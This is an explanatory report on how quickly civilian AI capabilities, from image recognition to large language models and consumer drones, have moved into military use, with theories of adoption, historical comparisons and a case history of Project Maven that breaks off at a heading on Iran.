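# How quickly civilian AI capabilities have migrated into military use

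## What counts as migration and how the lag is measured

Civilian artificial intelligence (AI) migrates into military use when armed forces take up models, software and devices that companies and universities first made for civilian purposes. Most recent cases involve computer vision (software that detects and classifies objects in images or video), small consumer drones that now often carry such software, or large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text and code in answer to written instructions. The speed of migration matters to anyone deciding whether to release a powerful model or restrict sales of chips and software abroad. Governments have time to react if armed forces take ten years to make use of a civilian release, but most of the useful decisions come before the release if it takes ten weeks.

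### Spin-off and spin-on

Technology moves in both directions between the civilian and military sectors. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, defines spin-off as the movement of military technologies into commercial use. Spin-on is the reverse, in which the government uses commercial technology to strengthen its forces or equip them more cheaply. The survey's examples of spin-on include the Air Force's KC-10A, which was a modified DC-10 airliner, and an Army light cargo vehicle, which was a modified Chevy Blazer.

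Migration begins only when a military does something with a technology. It is therefore narrower than "dual use", a term often used in its place. A technology is dual-use if it has both military and commercial applications, whether or not both sectors have adopted it. Almost any capable AI model is dual-use on the day it comes out, so the label can't be used to measure how quickly militaries take up the technology.

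During the Cold War, technology moved largely from military to civilian use, because defence budgets funded so much of the research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021), American defence research made up 36% of the world's research and development spending in 1960, but only 3.1% in 2019. Within the United States, the federal government's share of research spending fell from 65% to 21% over the same years, while the share of business rose from 33% to 71%. After inflation, federal spending more than doubled, while business spending grew to more than fifteen times its 1960 level.

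AI is an extreme case of the same shift. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from a university. The list is hand-picked and would miss a secret military model, but the private money behind the civilian models is hard to match. Quartz, summarising the same index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut Pentagon research by about a third, or $4.5 billion. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) suggests that technology firms' own research spending might soften the loss.

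### The milestones and the lag

A military does not adopt a technology on a single day. Four milestones mark the way, usually in this order:

1. Military research use: a military laboratory or academy tests or adapts the capability.
2. First contract or tender: a military buys it, or publishes an invitation to bid.
3. First operational use: a unit relies on it in a real mission.
4. Routine use at scale: many units use it as an ordinary part of their work.

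The migration lag is then a subtraction:

lag = date of the military milestone − date of civilian availability

Any measure of the lag needs to state how it dates both civilian availability and military use, because each date involves a choice. Civilian availability can begin with a research paper, which lets a skilled team rebuild the method, with a product release, which serves any customer the seller accepts, or with an open-weight release, when a developer posts a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The sensible choice depends on the adopter. The product release can be the starting point for an American command, which can buy the product. An army under sanctions often can't, so its lag may start only with the open weights, or with the paper if it has good enough engineers.

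In an invented example, researchers publish a method for translating radio speech in January 2020. One company starts selling an app built on it in January 2022, and another posts the weights of an equally good model in January 2023. An army laboratory tests the published method in July 2021. The army signs its first contract in July 2023, uses the software on a mission in January 2024 and has it in most units by January 2026. The lags, in months, are as follows.

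| Clock starts at | Research use | First contract | First operational use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 18 | 42 | 48 | 72 |
| Product release | −6 | 18 | 24 | 48 |
| Open-weight release | −18 | 6 | 12 | 36 |

The lag can be six months if measured from open weights to contract, two years from product to first mission, or six years from paper to routine use. The negative numbers are also correct, because the laboratory worked from the paper before there was a product to buy.

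Real cases diverge just as widely. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to consumers and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. The essay is by a director at Google's public-sector business, who has an obvious interest in the story. Measured from product release to military availability, the lag is zero. Yet the Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, its internal portal for such models, only in December 2025, some three years after companies first offered generative AI to the general public. The zero lag measures how fast a new version reaches the military through an existing channel, whereas the three years include the time taken to set up that channel. The essay also gives a figure of 54 days from the order to launch the portal until its debut. Because that count starts with a decision inside the Pentagon,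 it measures how fast officials carried out an order rather than a migration lag.

### Channels

The way a capability enters military use affects how quickly it arrives and what evidence it leaves. The simplest way is to buy a commercial service, where the military pays for access to a model that stays on the vendor's or a cloud company's servers. Much of the civilian market already works this way. Of the 95 models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, developers released 45 through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The military has little to build, but the vendor can set conditions or refuse the sale.

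Modifying consumer hardware needs no such consent. A workshop buys civilian drones or parts and converts them, as both sides in Ukraine have done with FPV drones. These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through a live video link. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes a Ukrainian startup, The Fourth Law, that supplies AI guidance modules at $300 per drone. Investigators have also found Nvidia's Jetson processors, compact computers that run AI on the device, in Russian and Ukrainian drones. Russia gets its supply through grey-market traders. When soldiers improvise like this, the first mission can come before the first formal contract, reversing the usual order of the milestones.

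Downloading open weights or code leaves even less evidence, because it requires no invoice and the vendor need not know. Outsiders usually learn of it when the users publish a paper or when a tender names the model.

A military can also contract an integrator, a firm that embeds another company's model in a larger system it builds. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven has been in development since 2017, years before Claude existed, so the date on an integrator's contract may not show when a particular model was added to the system.

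Finally, a military can commission a government version of a civilian product. One example is ChatGPT Mil, which OpenAI supplies for unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports early deployments of other frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) tuned for military work. The lag for these versions should be measured from the release of the civilian original, because measuring from the release of the military version would always give a lag near zero.

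### Accreditation and classified networks

Before American personnel may put official data into a commercial model, the service that hosts it has to pass security accreditation. The Defense Information Systems Agency, part of the Pentagon, maintains the guide that sets the requirements for cloud services, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*. A service that meets them receives a provisional authorization, and the DoD's guide for military cloud users (2025) requires units to choose from services that hold one. The system the unit then runs needs an Authority to Operate, the formal permission to switch it on. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) records an Authority to Operate for the department's own language-model tool, months before GenAI.mil opened.

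Security requirements rise with the sensitivity of the data, in steps that the Pentagon calls Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 covers information up to Secret. It requires a dedicated environment that connects only to classified networks, according to *IL5 vs. IL6* by the software vendor Knox Systems. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* says that assessors for Level 6 start from the High baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's general security programme for cloud services, and add military controls. Because a classified network is cut off from the public internet, someone also has to install the model inside it. A model can therefore be in daily use for unclassified work such as travel forms while still being far from use in war planning.

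Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. In October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a platform meant to speed up accreditation for software vendors. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that frontier models will soon help with the security testing.

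### Where the measurements go wrong

Secrecy hides early military use. Claude reportedly played a role in the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but Steckler notes that what it did there remains unclear. An operational use earlier than the first one on the public record may still be classified, which would make the measured lag longer than the real one.

Dating adoption from announcements, by contrast, can make the lag look too short. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August, and a dispute over contract terms kept Claude off the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise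 genAI portal*). Using the December statement would therefore date the adoption of ChatGPT and Grok more than eight months too early and wrongly count Claude as adopted. Hardware programmes also miss their announced dates. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator initiative would field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline.

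Most failed adoptions are either never recorded or recorded as successes. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones under one command. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, describes units that deployed without their Shadows because they had better surveillance aircraft in the field. The Army was still publishing papers praising the scheme in 2024, months after announcing its end, and kept it until 2025. The Shadow was a military drone, so this is not a case of civilian technology moving into military use, but nothing suggests that the Army would report a failed commercial chatbot more candidly. Case histories will therefore over-represent technologies that worked. Even a successful adoption can be reversed, as with the Pentagon's move to take its classified work off Anthropic's models.

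Averaging only completed cases can make migration seem to be speeding up when it isn't, because recent technologies can only show short lags so far. Suppose that ten capabilities appear in January 2016 and ten more in January 2024, and that in each group one takes a year to reach routine military use, one takes two years, and so on up to ten. By December 2026, all of the older group have reached routine use, after an average of 5.5 years, but only two of the younger group have, after an average of 1.5 years. An analyst who averages these completed cases will wrongly conclude that migration has become almost four times as fast. To avoid this error, analysts can include the capabilities that have not yet reached routine use and compare both groups over the same length of time. In this example, two of the ten capabilities in each group reached routine use within two years.

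### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of military adoption explain which obstacles should matter, and earlier technologies have complete histories, from invention to routine use, which AI does not yet have. Case histories give the order and dates of the milestones, but only for famous cases. Procurement records, from American contracts to Chinese tenders, give firm dates for what a military asked for or paid for, but they do not prove that anything reached a unit. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counts about five times as many Pentagon AI contracts in 2026 as in 2022, which is good evidence of buying but only weak evidence that units use what was bought. Industry data show who has the money and the models.

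Patents have so far been a disappointing way to trace the flow of knowledge between civilian and military AI. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, searched patents from EU countries between 2008 and mid-2018 and examined 2,438 citations. None linked a patent in the main AI class with one in the weapons classes. They read this as evidence against easy diffusion from civilian to military industry, but concede that firms may rely on secret patents or trade secrets, or may rent machine learning as a service. Much military AI arrives through such services, so the result probably reflects the limits of patent data more than a lack of diffusion. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) found no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread, after controlling for other factors. However, its patents come from organisations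 that serve defence, so it bears more on spin-off than on spin-on.

User counts come closest to measuring the fourth milestone, but they can count a person who opened a chatbot once the same as a planner who depends on it every day. Interviewers can distinguish the two, but only among the few people they reach.

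## Theories of military adoption and the record of earlier technologies

Scholars disagree about what slows armed forces in adopting a useful technology that is already on sale. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points to money and organisation. Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, points to the civilian economy, while Andrea and Mauro Gilli stress how hard modern weapons are to build. Their theories lead to different forecasts for AI and can be roughly tested against the adoption of radio, submarines and aeroplanes.

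### Cost and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory.

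In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applies the theory to AI. How quickly a military technology spreads depends largely on whether civilians want it too, because companies sell across borders and competitors copy profitable products. Railways could carry nineteenth-century armies to the front, but commercial demand for fast shipping helped build dense networks around the world, so no country could easily keep a military lead in rail. Stealth technology has no civilian market and spreads slowly.

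Organisational trouble starts when a technology interferes with what a service regards as its main job, or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the world's best battleship navy, and at first it valued carriers mainly for aircraft that could spot for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield.

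Horowitz expects a similar split within AI. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video with computer vision, was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, met bureaucratic resistance, and the US military did not fund its production. Both projects belonged to the world's richest military, so a shortage of money is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

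The theory is harder to use for predicting adoption than for explaining it afterwards. In an exchange about suicide terrorism published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics object that Horowitz measures an organisation's flexibility by its age, when its size would be a better guide. If scholars can't agree on how to measure flexibility, they can explain almost any delay afterwards by calling the organisation rigid. Horowitz concedes that arguments from military culture run a related risk of being circular, because it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

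Still, the theory has passed one test of prediction. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* compares forecasts from Kreuzer's 2014 dissertation with ten years of war in Azerbaijan, Yemen, Ukraine and elsewhere. Large strategic drones had spread little and small tactical ones widely, as Kreuzer had predicted. He was assessing his own forecasts, but he had published them before most of those wars.

### General-purpose technologies

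Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. These keep improving for decades, come to be used in almost every sector, and deliver their full benefits only after people have changed the machines and habits around them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that a country gains on its rivals by spreading such a technology through its economy faster than they do, regardless of where it was invented. The book's reviewer in *Asia Policy* (2025) found this argument "provocative albeit unsatisfying".

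*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) applies the argument to armed forces, using electricity as its case. Electricity changed war through searchlights, telephones, radio and fire control for guns, and by making factories more productive. These changes took decades, partly because armies could not keep the skilled people they needed. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilian employers offered about $100 for similar skills. The Army had also wired its coastal forts for direct current while industry was moving to alternating current, and eventually had to switch to the civilian standard.

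Horowitz suggests, as one scenario, that if commercial firms keep leading AI, military uses will spread quickly around the world and narrow the gap between strong and weak forces. Ding and Dafoe reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that buying one electrical generator does not electrify an army. Imperial Russia trained scientists and subsidised its electrical industry, yet in 1914 one of its two main armies at Tannenberg had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a small group of specialists rather than a whole electrical industry.

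Much of this disagreement is about which milestone counts as adoption. Horowitz's commercial scenario could be right about first contracts and early missions even if Ding and Dafoe are right that routine use across a force takes far longer. Ding also applies the point to China in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), arguing that the country is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it and citing Chinese businesses' slow uptake of industrial software and robots. On this view, counts of Chinese papers and patents would overstate how much AI the PLA, China's armed forces, can use.

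Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its slow build-up could last until around the 2050s. That forecast is fragile. It adds about forty years, the time American industry took to electrify, to the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. But they date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, more than seventy years after the dynamo of 1866, and adding that interval instead would give the 2080s. They also note some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have produced gains sooner. Their journal accepted the article in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, so they could not have observed how armies would use it.

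### Complexity and copying

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that it used to be easy for one state to copy another's best weapons and no longer is. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each added part can interfere with many others. Engineers learn to manage those interactions by trial and error, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully write down.

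The article compares two attempts to copy foreign weapons. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete, in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite having little access to British know-how. China had far more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for stealth aircraft, and it spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet in 2019, more than twenty years after China started work, Gilli and Gilli still judged its fighter inferior to the F-22.

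Their argument is relevant to spin-on because they also think civilian industry has become less useful for making weapons. During the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting production. Developing a modern fighter requires stealth coatings, supersonic wind tunnels and test pilots with combat experience, none of which a commercial firm is likely to have.

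This reasoning applies much better to aircraft than to trained AI models. Building a frontier model takes a lot of tacit knowledge, but the finished model is a file, and anyone who downloads open weights gets an exact copy. Horowitz makes the similar point that training an algorithm can take a great deal of computing, while running it takes much less. The difficulty that Gilli and Gilli describe returns when engineers try to build the model into a weapon.

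Their record on drones is mixed for the same reason. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) predicted that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power, because many countries could not afford or operate the supporting systems. The prediction holds up reasonably well for large drones that depend on such systems, but they did not anticipate FPV drones, which need far less support and which Russia and Ukraine now build by the million.

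### What the theories predict

The entries below apply these scholars' arguments to an office chatbot, a cheap FPV drone and an aircraft that can fight without a pilot's control. None of the scholars wrote forecasts for exactly these three products.

| Theory | Office chatbot | Cheap FPV drone | Autonomous combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Fast: cheap per user and no threat to an elite | Fast to buy, slower to build units around | Slow: expensive and a threat to pilots |
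| General-purpose technology (Ding and Dafoe) | Early purchase, but decades before the full effect | Fast as a single device, slower as part of a wider change | Slow without many AI engineers to draw on |
| Complexity (Gilli and Gilli) | Easy to run, hard to build at the frontier | Easy to copy | Very hard to copy, even with stolen designs |

All three expect slow adoption of the autonomous aircraft, but for different reasons, which matter for policy. Horowitz observes that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous version of it would look identical from outside, because the difference is software. If the main obstacle is pilots protecting their status, a determined government could remove it fairly quickly. Gilli and Gilli would answer that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons, which a government order would not fix.

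The theories differ more sharply over chatbots. Horowitz's reasoning suggests that chatbots should spread quickly, while Ding and Dafoe would expect many people to have access long before the military changes how it works. Counting user accounts can't show which view is right, because both allow for many early users.

### Normal or abnormal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a technology that will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They separate the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the development of products built with it and from the later stages in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. Progress at one stage need not carry over to the next. A model can score well on tests without anyone having made a useful product from it, and a useful product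 can go unused while an organisation works out how to change its routines.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for the military, which they say has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, published by Lawfare, tries to supply that analysis. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that armed forces lack the brakes that slow everyone else down:

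- Rivalry rewards even a small advantage, so commanders prepare for the worst and adopt early. A hospital has no enemy racing it to install new software, and its doctors may be liable if the software causes harm.
- Procurement rules let officials bypass normal buying when they declare an urgent need. The Pentagon's AI strategy goes further and threatens to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.
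- Other people bear the cost of mistakes. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and civilians in a war zone may pay for faulty targeting.
- Secrecy keeps out the courts, journalists and researchers who expose faults in civilian products.

*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes AI tools that went from development to combat in months, including Maven's first software, which took less than a year. War also shortens testing. Ukraine invites foreign defence firms to try their products at the front, where they don't have to wait months for permits.

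The best reply to Sullivan comes from Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, who points out that the US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the final version in 2025. Changing how soldiers fight should be harder. Steckler thinks that a total war against an equally strong enemy would lower most, but not all, of the eight kinds of barrier he identifies, and that the changes might then come too late. Building factories and retraining units takes time even when money is plentiful.

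Two of Sullivan's points also give reason to doubt that armed forces adopt technology quickly. An institution that doesn't bear the cost of failure can buy a great deal that it never uses. Sullivan notes that many costly weapons projects never reached the battlefield, so fast spending doesn't guarantee fast adoption. Secrecy shields the armed forces but also slows them, because classified networks require extra security checks.

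The "normal" view also has a weakness, since it relies on examples of technologies that needed new wiring, buildings or machines at every site. Once a military has a working portal, a new model can reach every user as an update, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did on GenAI.mil. Sullivan is probably right about first operational use, especially for countries at war, but Steckler's evidence makes the slow forecast more believable for routine use in a peacetime force.

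### Dates from earlier technologies

Ding and Dafoe give dates that allow a rough calculation of how long earlier technologies took to spread. "Military introduction" means the date when a force first had the equipment, which may be later than the first contract. The last column gives the time from the starting point to widespread use.

| Technology | Starting point | Military introduction | Early use in war | Widespread use | Years |
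|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at sea | 1888, Hertz demonstrates radio waves | 1900, British fleet | 1904–05, Russo-Japanese War | 1914, Royal Navy | 26 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1888, as above | 1916–18 | 1916–18, with very poor results | 1938, German air force | 50 |
| Electrically powered miniguns | 1886, induction motor | 1950s | 1960s, Vietnam War | 1960s, US forces | about 80 |
| Submarine | 1900, USS *Holland* | 1900, US Navy | 1914–18 | 1913, all leading navies | 13 |

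The aeroplane moved into military use faster than radio did. Gilli and Gilli date its invention to 1903, and by the First World War car makers were converting their factories to build aircraft. Mass production therefore began within about fifteen years of the first flight, funded by wartime spending.

Ding and Dafoe present the submarine as quick and electricity as slow, but the submarine's adoption is measured from a finished naval vessel, and radio's from a laboratory demonstration. Counted from military introduction, radio at sea took 14 years to become widespread and the submarine took 13, so the gap almost disappears for the leading force. The submarine still spread further, because its date covers every leading navy and radio's covers only Britain's. Most of radio's extra delay came before any navy had a set, when inventors were still turning a discovery into equipment.

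The US Navy's adoption of radio fits Horowitz's account. The Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw the ability to receive orders from shore as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

Laser-guided bombs were also adopted slowly during the Cold War. American forces used early versions in Vietnam, but Kreps writes that the bombs then spent years in trials or niche roles while the services argued and updated their doctrine. By contrast, soldiers in the 1990s started carrying commercial GPS receivers before their armies had organised training or maintenance for them. The receivers threatened nobody's job and required no new units. Of these cases, they are probably the closest parallel to a soldier using a public chatbot.

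Like other case histories, these leave out most of the technologies that failed. In 1896 one writer expected electric rays to revolutionise warfare, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition stores from afar. Neither weapon arrived, so the table has no lag for either. Larger samples have the same problem. A review by Horowitz and Pindyck, which Ding and Dafoe cite, covers sixty military innovations drawn from 73 books and articles. Few people write books about equipment that an army tried and abandoned, so such a sample is likely to miss many failures.

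An average that includes only technologies militaries successfully adopted can estimate how long successful adoption took, but not how likely it was. It excludes, for example, the Soviet Union's attempt at carrier warfare, which failed after decades of work and so has no completion date.

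## Case history of image recognition in Project Maven

Computer vision went from its civilian breakthrough to an American drone mission in about five years, and took almost nine more to reach 100,000 military accounts. Both steps happened through Project Maven, and public records give dates for most of the stages in between.

### The civilian starting point

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest. Every team trained its software on the same 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then had it name the objects in images it had not seen. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the software's five best guesses.

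In October 2012 the SuperVision team won the ImageNet image recognition challenge with an error rate of 16.4%. The runner-up had 26.2%, according to *Deep Image* (2015). SuperVision used a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from labelled examples, while earlier entries had relied on features that engineers designed by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) calls the result a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries used such networks a year later. The 2013 winner, the company Clarifai, later worked for Maven.

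*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the contest's winning error rate was 3.57% by 2015, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and 2.25% by 2017. The migration lag is still best measured from 2012, because any skilled laboratory could copy the method from then on. An army that wanted proof of human-level accuracy could reasonably have waited until 2015. Even then, the contest results were weak evidence of how well the method would work on drone video, where a truck seen from above may be only a few pixels.

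### From the memo to the first mission

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes teams that worked around the clock to review a fraction of one drone's footage, counting cars and people and typing the totals into spreadsheets.

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wrote that the Pentagon had taken only "tentative steps" with deep learning, the family of methods that includes SuperVision's network. Some military research use must therefore have come earlier, but it has no firm public date. The new team's first job was to supply software to detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against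 the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to integrate the software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints.

The team began with six people, none of them an AI expert. Outside specialists had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and in which an occasional mistake would not cost lives. Counting objects in video met that description, but a civilian image classifier could not do the job as it stood. The team had to add several things:

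- **Military training data.** The first goal was to recognise 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. It needed that many because altitude, camera angle, resolution and crowding all change how an object looks.
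- **Computers.** The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars on moving to the cloud, but had not designed any of that infrastructure for training neural networks. Maven built its own clusters of graphics processors.
- **Links to sensors and screens.** The software had to accept video from three types of drone, the ScanEagle, Gray Eagle and Reaper, and show its detections to analysts in a form they could use. Analysts tried early versions while the labelling was still going on, and their complaints changed the design.
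- **Secure places to work.** Much of the data was classified, so labellers needed access to classified networks. The contractor ECS Federal later adapted a network it had built for sharing information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, so that new companies could join without long delays.

Maven received funding in June 2017, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017). In early December, analysts used its first algorithms on real drone missions against ISIS. The often-repeated claim that Maven took six months is based on the funding date, but it took a little over seven months from the memo. Allen puts the cost at about $70 million and reports strong praise from the analysts, but the article appeared within three weeks of the first mission and gives no figures for how many objects the software missed or misidentified.

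### Google's withdrawal and the new suppliers

Google signed a contract in September 2017 to let the Pentagon use Google's AI tools to analyse drone footage. Employees protested, and on 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract, as Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Work would continue until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, according to The Intercept (2018).

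The Pentagon had started signing new suppliers six months before that date. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists four contracts and one cooperative agreement awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. Three contracts went to ECS Federal and one to MORSE Corporation, which tested the software. The cooperative agreement was with Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions.

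ECS acted as an integrator, hiring other companies for particular tasks and dropping those that did poorly. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts at least 21 software and AI companies on the project, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Clarifai. Interviewees put the number as high as 70. The managers sometimes gave two vendors the same task and compared the results. Palantir began as one of ECS's many subcontractors and became the main supplier of the user interface.

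The programme's dates show no gap after Google left, probably because the method was public and dozens of firms could train a competent image classifier by 2018. Public records can't rule out a loss of quality while the firms that replaced it caught up.

### From detection to a target list

Project Maven is the whole programme. The Maven Smart System is the platform that grew out of it, in which Palantir's software combines the detections with other information. *CSIS's What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by analysts at a Washington think tank, and the Pentagon's own demonstrations show roughly how a detection becomes a strike:

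1. People label objects in military imagery, and developers train computer-vision models on the labels.
2. The models scan drone and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label. If it looks right, a few clicks turn the detection into an entry in the targeting workflow.
4. The platform places the entry on a map alongside friendly forces, civilian populations and other intelligence. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
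5. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to the target.
6. Commanders choose an option and approve or reject the strike. Analysts then use surveillance feeds to assess the damage.

Most of what Maven now does goes well beyond image recognition. In 2017 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". People still approve each strike, but the software now suggests what to look at and which weapon to use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

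The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much of the work of turning a video tool into a targeting tool, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. About every 90 days, developers brought a new version and soldiers tested it, eventually firing live rounds at practice targets. One algorithm got worse at detecting objects when the weather changed, and the developers had to improve it. At other times, operators switched algorithms off because they had become less accurate.

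Probasco, who interviewed people on the project in 2023 and 2024, found that Maven's move from intelligence to artillery caused friction. Intelligence officials had other plans for the money, and some soldiers thought the software did not work. This fits Horowitz's theory quite well, since Maven met more resistance once it went beyond tedious counting and spread from one professional community to another.

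### Contracts, accreditation and accounts

The first large contract for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million over five years, came in May 2024, more than six years after the first mission. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. A further contract, worth up to $99.8 million over five years, gave all the military services access, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*.

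In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the main contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A ceiling is the most the government may order, so the increase shows expected demand, not spending. If CSIS is right that officials added Smart System work to the billion-dollar contract only in the autumn of 2025, the increase did not apply to the platform until months later.

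Part of Maven had become a programme of record by 2024, under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. A programme of record has its own continuing line in the US defence budget, so it depends less on temporary research money. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September. The order also moved the power to grant the system's Authority to Operate from the NGA to the Pentagon's research office. One former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the rushed transition had probably left security flaws.

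NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025. It reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with security accreditation for classified networks, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Although American forces already used the product, NATO needed about 15 months to approve it and put it fully into service, twice as long as Project Maven took to get from its founding memo to its first mission.

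American use grew faster. The NGA's director said that the number of users had quadrupled in a year to about 20,000 (Defense Daily, *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*), a level CSIS dates to May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number doubled about every seven months from May 2025 to September 2026, and Palantir claims a doubling every six months.

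The figure of 100,000 is an upper limit on the number of people who use Maven's image recognition for targeting, because the system also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, as *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports. Other signs of routine use are harder to inflate than a user count. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the Army is building the system into its courses. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), which leaves officers who relied on those systems little choice but to use it. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has had a wider licence since 1 October 2026, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*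 (Terrill, 2026) reports that all its commands can now use the system.

### The targeting figures from Iran

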